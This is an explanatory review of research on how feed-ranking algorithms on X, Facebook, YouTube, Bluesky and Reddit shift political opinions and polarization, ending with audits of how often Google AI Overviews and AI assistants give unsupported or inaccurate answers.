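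### Switching the algorithm on at X

Gauthier and colleagues could do this without X's cooperation because X let users choose their feed. Of the 4,965 people in the experiment, 76% had been using the engagement-ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to one of the two feeds, so they could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

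The table shows the averages after seven weeks. The participant counts apply only to the first two rows. Slightly fewer people answered the question about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and about half let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

| | Stayed on chronological (626 people) | Switched on (580) | Stayed on engagement-ranked (1,918) | Switched off (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
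| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has an unfavourable view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved every row about four to seven percentage points in a conservative direction. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out the few answers that happened to change. The index rose by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

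Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.017 SD, well within what chance would produce. This comparison included about three times as many people as the one for switching the algorithm on, enough that it would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 SD back toward liberal positions.

In the first three rows, people who had just switched to the engagement-ranked feed ended up close to people who had been on it all along. This would be expected if most of the algorithm's effect occurs within weeks and had already occurred in the long-standing users. But users chose their original feeds themselves, and only the comparisons within each half of the table are randomised, so the two halves may differ for other reasons.

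Neither turning X's algorithm on nor turning it off changed affective polarization or which party people identified with, which matches the results of the Meta experiments. Feelings about the parties can change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues shifted them by re-ranking hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). But these feelings are usually older and firmer than opinions about this year's news. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo who was not involved in the study, emphasises that the algorithm did not convert anyone to another party.

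The results seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to test these differences reliably.

### How follows could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm shows people posts by political activists, that people then follow some of these activists, and that they keep seeing the activists' posts even if they later turn the algorithm off. They have evidence for each step, though some of it is weak.

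A browser extension recorded the posts in each participant's engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. Posts by political activists made up 21.5% of the chronological feed and 27.3% of the engagement-ranked one, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The engagement-ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one.

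People who switched to this feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but did not follow more liberal accounts. Exposure alone cannot explain the difference, because the algorithm raised the share of posts from activists on both sides by similar amounts, from 8.4% to 11.0% for conservatives and from 12.9% to 16.1% for liberals. Many liberal users may already have followed the liberal activists they liked, or the conservative activists may have been better at winning followers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

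To see how the new follows would affect feeds without the algorithm, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people assigned to the engagement-ranked feed. These contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but this is good evidence that some of the algorithm's influence on what users see remains after they turn it off.

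The evidence does not show that the change in opinions lasts after users turn the algorithm off. Nature Asia reports that it does, but this is an inference from the accounts people followed, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again.

It is also uncertain whether the follows caused the change in opinions, because the researchers assigned feeds at random but people chose whom to follow. People may have moved to the right because of posts from accounts they never followed, or because they saw less than half as much from news organisations. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, gives weight to the last explanation. She told Science Media Centre Spain that more radical voices fill the space the traditional media leave.

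Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which a chronological feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In 2020 the Meta project studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paused some of their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also changes how people spend their time and whom they talk to, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of the accounts people follow.

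### How far the X result extends

The most important finding comes from comparing 580 people with another 626, all of whom had been using a feed that most X users did not choose. People on this feed were a little older than the other participants, more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and to have a college degree (63% against 56%), and they used X more often and more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on such characteristics.

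Reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits. People who turn an algorithm off may value control, or may already have noticed that the algorithm changes their mood or views. If they are unusually responsive to it, switching it on would have less effect on everyone else. The difference between switching on and switching off would then come from differences between the two groups of people, not from a lasting effect of the algorithm. The researchers say they cannot rule this out.

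Many of the users on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, too. Twitter introduced an engagement-ranked feed in 2016, and it became the default after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *X’s Algorithm Pushes Users to Lean More Conservative, Researchers Find*. If early exposure has lasting effects, some should have been present before the study, so a further shift in seven weeks is a little surprising. The 2023 algorithm may have promoted different accounts from the earlier one, or the effects may fade and then return. A cleaner test would randomly assign feeds to people opening their first account and follow them for a year or more. Nyhan and colleagues also call for experiments on new users.

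The results on X may differ from Meta's partly because political posts made up a smaller share of what Facebook users saw, which gave the algorithm fewer opportunities to change their views. In 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American Facebook user saw. In the X experiment, the figure was 46.5% on the chronological feed and 50.2% on the engagement-ranked one. The two studies classified posts differently and the X participants were unusually active, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter much.

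The type of question may also matter. The Meta researchers mainly measured polarization, or how far apart people are, which would not change if an algorithm moved Democrats and Republicans to the right by the same amount. This cannot be the whole explanation, because switching the algorithm off at X had no effect on opinions about particular issues either.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, considers the X and Meta results complementary. He thinks X's algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. The same algorithm could push opinion the other way in a country where the most engaging accounts are on the left. Gauthier and colleagues emphasise the preferences of a platform's owner more, but they note that an earlier study found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content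 well before Musk took over. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

The estimate of 0.12 SD is for an algorithm that X has since replaced. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that findings from one-off field experiments on online behaviour go out of date quickly because platforms change fast. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is more likely to apply elsewhere, because people can follow accounts on most platforms and seldom unfollow them later.

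### YouTube's recommendations

In a 2018 column, Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommendations, which appear beside and after each video, lead viewers toward ever more extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and YouTube's recommendations for them.

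In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, while the recommendations were evenly split for others. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately afterwards.

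The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Random clicking would have produced a change of about 12 points in each case. People also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

Opinions hardly changed. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Among moderates, the first video's slant sometimes had a larger effect than the slant of the recommendations. So the videos could persuade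 people a little, but changing one recommendation in four usually did not change what people watched enough to measurably affect their opinions.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. The researchers had to construct these sequences because the real recommendations they had collected did not become more extreme, and an extreme video tended to lead to slightly milder ones. Participants could not choose what to watch, which should have made the treatment stronger. Even so, sequences that grew more extreme changed opinions no more than sequences that stayed at the same level.

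These results are evidence against the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. They are much weaker evidence about slow effects, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the average session lasted 23 minutes. The recommendations also did not draw on each person's viewing history, and YouTube may have changed its system in response to criticism before the researchers collected their data in the 2020s. The study could not have detected an effect limited to a small number of susceptible people. It also could not test the process that Gauthier and colleagues propose for X, because a single session gave participants no time to build up subscriptions that would shape what they saw in later weeks.

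## Whether changing what a feed rewards changes its users

Replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook in 2020, it reduced uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have had effects that cancelled out. Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed what it rewards. To decide what to change, they need to know what engagement ranking promotes.

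### What engagement ranking promotes

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that posts about the other political side attract more engagement. But this is only a correlation, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for the same person at the same time to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the person followed. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, about twenty tweets in total, in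 a shuffled order.

The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, enough to move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 SD. The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. They made readers angrier (0.27 SD) and left them feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). When the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets' content, the pattern was the same.

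For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed.

An obvious remedy is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers felt no better about the other party than after reading the engagement-ranked tweets. The pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had picked half of it. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil posts from the other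 side that people want to read.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how the mismatch arises. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared these with the values users said they held. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the values in posts from followed accounts correlated with users' own at 0.30, while the values X's ranking promoted correlated with them at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the Republican figure was slightly positive.

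Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched their values much less, and the posts Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values (−0.07). When a user replies to an infuriating post to argue with it, the ranker may show them more posts like it, especially since X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues have not tested it experimentally, and only 6.8% of the actions they recorded were replies.

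### How a reward for engagement feeds on itself

An audit captures a feed at one moment, but a real ranker keeps learning from how people respond to its earlier rankings. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study this feedback loop. Visitors saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one and then said whether they would like or share it.

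In a first experiment, 432 people saw articles in random order. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so people were roughly twice as likely to click on the top article as on the tenth. They also clicked on articles from their own side more often than chance would predict. People with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

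In the second experiment, the responses of 1,534 people reordered the lists for later visitors. In the neutral version, each click gave an article one point and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other version, a like or share added 100 more points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning visitors each saw a ranking based only on their own group's responses.

The extra points for likes give more weight to people with extreme views. Suppose 100 moderates click on one article and 35 of them like it, while 100 people with more extreme views click on another and 50 like it. If only clicks count, the articles tie at 100 points. If each like adds 100 points, the second article wins by 5,100 points to 3,600. It moves up the list, where moderates on the same side are more likely to click on it too.

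Clicks on extreme articles from the visitor's own side rose by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning visitors, and clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20%. Centrist articles averaged position 2.4 in the neutral ranking, 3.9 in the left-leaning group's and 5.5 in the right-leaning group's.

This is good evidence that the loop can work, but it doesn't show that the loop is equally strong on a real platform. In the experiment, a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone. On X in August 2026, a predicted like had only a slightly higher weight than a predicted click, and a reply had a weight 12.5 times higher. The experiment also introduced the reward and the separate rankings together, so only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. These suggest that the separate rankings did more to make the two sides' reading diverge. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured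 what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

### Re-ranking a live feed from the browser

To test whether a different ranking changes a feed's users, researchers need to control a real feed. Platforms rarely allow this, but a browser extension can do it without their permission. When a user opens X in a desktop browser, X sends a batch of posts to the page. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends it to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the page displays them as if X had sent them that way. The control group's posts also go through the server but come back in their original order, so that both groups experience the same delay.

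Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used this method on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. They targeted political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Their model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and classified it as hostile if it expressed at least four. By this standard, about one in ten posts in participants' feeds was hostile.

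After three days of normal use, the extension changed the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's politics, drawn from other participants' feeds. This raised exposure by 23%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

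The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (0.2 to 4.8). Either result would be weak evidence by itself because both intervals come close to zero, but the results came from separate groups and went in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts affect feelings. Neither effect differed significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

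In short surveys inside the feed, participants shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported 5 points more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, when people looked back on the week. The change in warmth toward the other party lasted at least until the next day, but nobody measured it after that. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

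Facebook's chronological feed also reduced the uncivil content users saw but did not change their feelings about the parties, perhaps because they saw so little politics. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, and the average was 32%. The same re-ranking would probably have less effect on X users who see few political posts.

### Five alternative rankers

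The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended the method to Facebook and Reddit as well as X, and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between the parties, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group.

The two algorithms chosen by the researchers use a formula much like X's, but with different ingredients. Classifiers estimate how far a post shows each of six qualities: reasoning, personal experience, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging* ranks posts by the average of the six. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* then subtracts penalties:

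score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Here "divisive rhetoric" combines traits such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and "toxicity" combines insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A post calling all dog owners selfish would lose points for stereotyping and insult, even if it was likely to attract many replies. A story about rescuing a dog would gain points for compassion and personal experience.

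The other three algorithms bring in posts from outside the user's feed. The table gives each one's effect on an index of affective polarization and the change in daily minutes on Facebook and X.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Facebook (minutes) | X (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
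| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal doubting the case for immigration | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts on the user's usual topics from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

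Taken together, the five algorithms lowered the index by 0.027 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.003 to 0.05). Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had individual effects distinguishable from zero, and the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the others. The 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap, one part of the index, was not statistically significant on its own at the usual threshold.

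The 1.5 degrees in the longer experiment and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, though Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. The 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth toward the other party alone, while about half of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling cooler toward their own party.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People dropped out of the treated and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably did not create the effect, but those who stay in a study for months may respond differently from those who leave. Although the experiment lasted six months, people had used the algorithms for only three to four months by the final survey, because the algorithms started between early September and late October.

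It is also unclear how much of the effect came from X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarization fell by 0.015 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. But among everyone who had used X for no more than five minutes a week, including non-users, the effect was still 0.027 SD.

### What an effect this small amounts to

Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so a drop of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of the increase. But the average gap among participants was about 40 degrees, so the drop closed less than 4% of it.

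The treatment was also small, because the extension could not alter feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media. Participants spent an average of only eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers. An algorithm that also ranked the feeds in their phone apps might have a larger effect, although nobody knows whether the effect grows in proportion to the time people spend on those feeds.

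The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives two more reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. People who become less polarized share fewer polarizing posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write more constructively.

Both arguments are plausible, but this experiment could not test them. The incentives could also teach people to game the classifiers. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that classifier because it mostly responded to comment length. On a platform that used it, people who wanted attention would have learned to write longer comments, and they might find similar ways to satisfy the other classifiers.

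A platform would also want to know whether changing its ranking reduces use. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in rates of liking and reposting. In the larger experiment, the five algorithms together reduced time on Facebook by about 0.37 minutes a day (roughly 7%) and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes (roughly 11%), but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes (roughly 11%). The researchers do not know why X differed. Its increase suggests that moving away from engagement ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform, though the Facebook result suggests that it sometimes does. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*.

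Along with warmer feelings, the researchers found a small rise in general trust in other people. They had also hoped to shift support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party and well-being, but detected no change in any of these.

### Feelings and beliefs about facts

None of the algorithms significantly affected news knowledge either. In each survey, participants saw five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and said which events had really happened. Even *Add News*, which was meant to inform people, had no significant effect on scores. Scores fell by 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats and rose insignificantly among Democrats, but this is one of dozens of subgroup comparisons and may be due to chance. Five headlines are also a crude test, since a person could learn a lot about inflation without hearing that a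 particular governor had vetoed a bill.

Feeds may have more effect on what people believe about one another. During the 2024 election, William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write the algorithms themselves without an extension, Brady told Northwestern University (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post about politics constantly.

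The engagement-ranked feed contained 13 to 17% more toxic posts than the chronological one. Its users judged less accurately what other people on Bluesky considered acceptable, and after the election they perceived more dislike between the parties. The third feed improved the accuracy of users' beliefs about what others found acceptable but did not significantly reduce animosity. Over the eight weeks, the researchers detected no change in how extreme users' positions on political issues were.

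Jason Burton and colleagues found that alternative ways of selecting content led people to more accurate and less polarized beliefs, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Their two-stage online experiment with US residents was more artificial than the experiments on Facebook, Reddit and X, which have not yet found a comparable gain in factual knowledge.

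## How much false or unsupported information feeds and AI answers deliver

The limited-effects view depends heavily on how much false information feeds and chatbots show most people. Researchers usually estimate this for feeds by counting content from websites with a record of publishing falsehoods, and for AI answers by counting statements that the cited pages do not support. Neither method counts falsehoods directly, because untrustworthy websites also publish true stories and unsupported statements may be correct.

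### False news in feeds

Before the 2016 US presidential election, posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook. But Budak and colleagues point out that these posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one post in 25,000.

The other percentages they collected are higher but still low. Around the same election, 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites were to sites researchers had classed as untrustworthy. Such sites supplied 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter during the campaign. A study that also counted television estimated that fake news sites made up 0.1% of the media Americans consumed. The figures differ partly because they are percentages of different totals, and most people spend far more time on television and entertainment than on political links. Americans guess that 65% of the news they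 see on social media is misinformation.

Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 100 users saw 1,000 such links in total, the average would be ten, but one person would have seen 800 and the others would have averaged about two. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. Around the 2016 election, the fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy websites.

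Most of these studies rate whole websites rather than individual articles, which overstates exposure when an untrustworthy site publishes something true and misses false articles on respectable sites. Many also lack data from phone apps. These errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion about the typical user. A bigger problem is that most of the data come from 2016 to 2021, before generative AI was widely used and before Meta replaced some of its moderation with user-written notes, a change that DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) mentions.

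Newer evidence on AI-made posts comes mainly from fact-checkers. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports that the British charity suspected AI was involved in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content had far greater volume and reach during the 2026 war in Iran than in earlier conflicts. Both are good evidence that fact-checkers now deal with much more of this material, but weaker evidence about ordinary feeds, because fact-checkers look for suspicious claims and a war produces an unusual number of them. There seems to be no published estimate of the share of posts in an ordinary feed that are AI-made. Such an estimate would also need to separate misleading posts from harmless ones.

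### Accurate stories that mislead

Counting falsehoods also leaves out true stories that mislead people. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to include them in a 2024 *Science* study that estimated how much different stories on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine.

They first ran experiments that measured how vaccine stories changed people's intention to get the vaccine. The best predictor of a drop was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health, as VaccineNation reports. Using ratings from members of the public and a machine-learning model, they then estimated the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook. Finally, they combined each link's estimated effect with the number of people who had seen it:

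total effect = Σ (people who saw the story × average change in their intention)

Suppose that a false story about microchips in the vaccine lowers the share of its readers who intend to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points. If 100,000 people read it, the expected result is 2,000 fewer people who intend to get vaccinated. An accurate story about a death after vaccination might lower the share by only half a point, but if 10 million people read it, the expected drop is 50,000 people.

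In the real results, stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but people saw few of them. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine had about 46 times as large a total effect, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. Many came from mainstream news outlets (MIT Sloan, 2024). One of the most widely seen was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. When millions of people get a vaccine in the same few months, some will die soon afterwards of unrelated causes, but readers can't tell this from a headline about one death.

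The 46-fold difference is an estimate built from several parts, and it assumes that stories affect people in their feeds roughly as they do in an experiment. It concerns people's intention to get the vaccine, not whether they got it. Unflagged stories may also be inaccurate, because fact-checkers review only a small share of what circulates. Still, these uncertainties would have to be enormous for the flagged stories to be the larger problem.

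The study therefore supports part of each side's case. Budak and colleagues are right that most people see little outright fake news, and the fake news about vaccines probably did little total damage. But low exposure to fake news does not show that feeds leave people well informed. It is also hard to say what a platform should do about an accurate newspaper report, since hiding it would keep true and possibly important information from readers.

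### What Google's AI Overviews add to their sources

Google calls its AI search answers AI Overviews. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The overall figure is low because Xu and colleagues sampled trending searches, which are often just the name of a team or a celebrity. Sport made up half the sample. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found overviews on 8.1% of trending searches but 51.5% of a more representative set. The choice of searches matters even more for politics. Overviews appeared on only 7.5% of the trending political searches in Xu and colleagues' audit, but on 93.8% of the political queries that Grossman and colleagues tested.

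To check the content, Xu and colleagues had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of all the pages its overview cited. The table gives the results, with an example of each verdict.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page reported |
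| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m.; the cited pages gave the start time and the usual length |
| Cited pages in conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024; one page gave 2023 and another 2024 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon; a cited page described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
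| Missing from the cited pages | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS; the cited pages named other sellers |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Most of these are claims that the cited pages do not mention, and such a claim may well be true. AXS may sell Coachella tickets, for example, even if none of the cited pages mentions it. A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. The share of false claims could therefore be higher or lower than 11.0%, which measures only how faithfully the overviews reflect their sources.

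Some of the 11.0% also comes from the method. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Forecasts on weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. But the model that split up the overviews missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, and nobody knows how well the cited pages supported those. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts in a test sample, so the judging seems reliable.

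About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but fewer than 3% had more unsupported claims than supported ones. A typical reader of an overview about a football match or a film therefore gets a mostly faithful summary, with perhaps one detail that isn't in its sources.

### Whether an unsupported answer is a wrong one

AI answers can become more accurate while the pages they link to support them less often, which gives readers less help in checking them. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* on a standard set of factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, when Google was using a newer model. The share answered correctly rose from 85% to 91%, as Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports. Among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The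 Decoder. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

The 56% counts whole answers, and one unsupported detail is enough to make an answer fail. It is therefore comparable to the 58% of overviews in the larger audit that had at least one unsupported claim, rather than to the much lower 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found.

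In a report carried by the Miami Herald, *The New York Times* also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate applies the test's error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an overview and that everyday searches are as hard as the test questions. The true number is probably very large, but this test isn't enough to estimate it.

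The results for health questions are less reassuring. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions, many of them long and detailed, to Google in September 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had citations. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

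In the audit by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the cited pages supported about 95% of health claims, but the audit covered only 74 overviews about trending topics. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used the stricter test of checking statements against the pages cited for them. The software Agnoli and colleagues used also tended to miss support that human reviewers could see, though the 56.7% includes a correction for this. The different questions probably matter too, since a worried parent's long description is harder to match to a web page than a question about a celebrity's illness.

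Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For some questions, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful statement that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it. Whether an overview's sources supported its statements did not predict how accurate it was. Support and accuracy must therefore be measured separately, because checking that a citation supports a sentence is worthwhile but does not establish that the medical advice is good.

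Better sources alone would not solve this, and researchers disagree about how good the present ones are. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible than the first page of search results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three results, which people are most likely to read. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews relied on less credible sources for sensitive topics. In the health study, the cited pages scored lower than the top five search results on four of six measures of credibility.

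### Tests of AI assistants on the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing (beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*).

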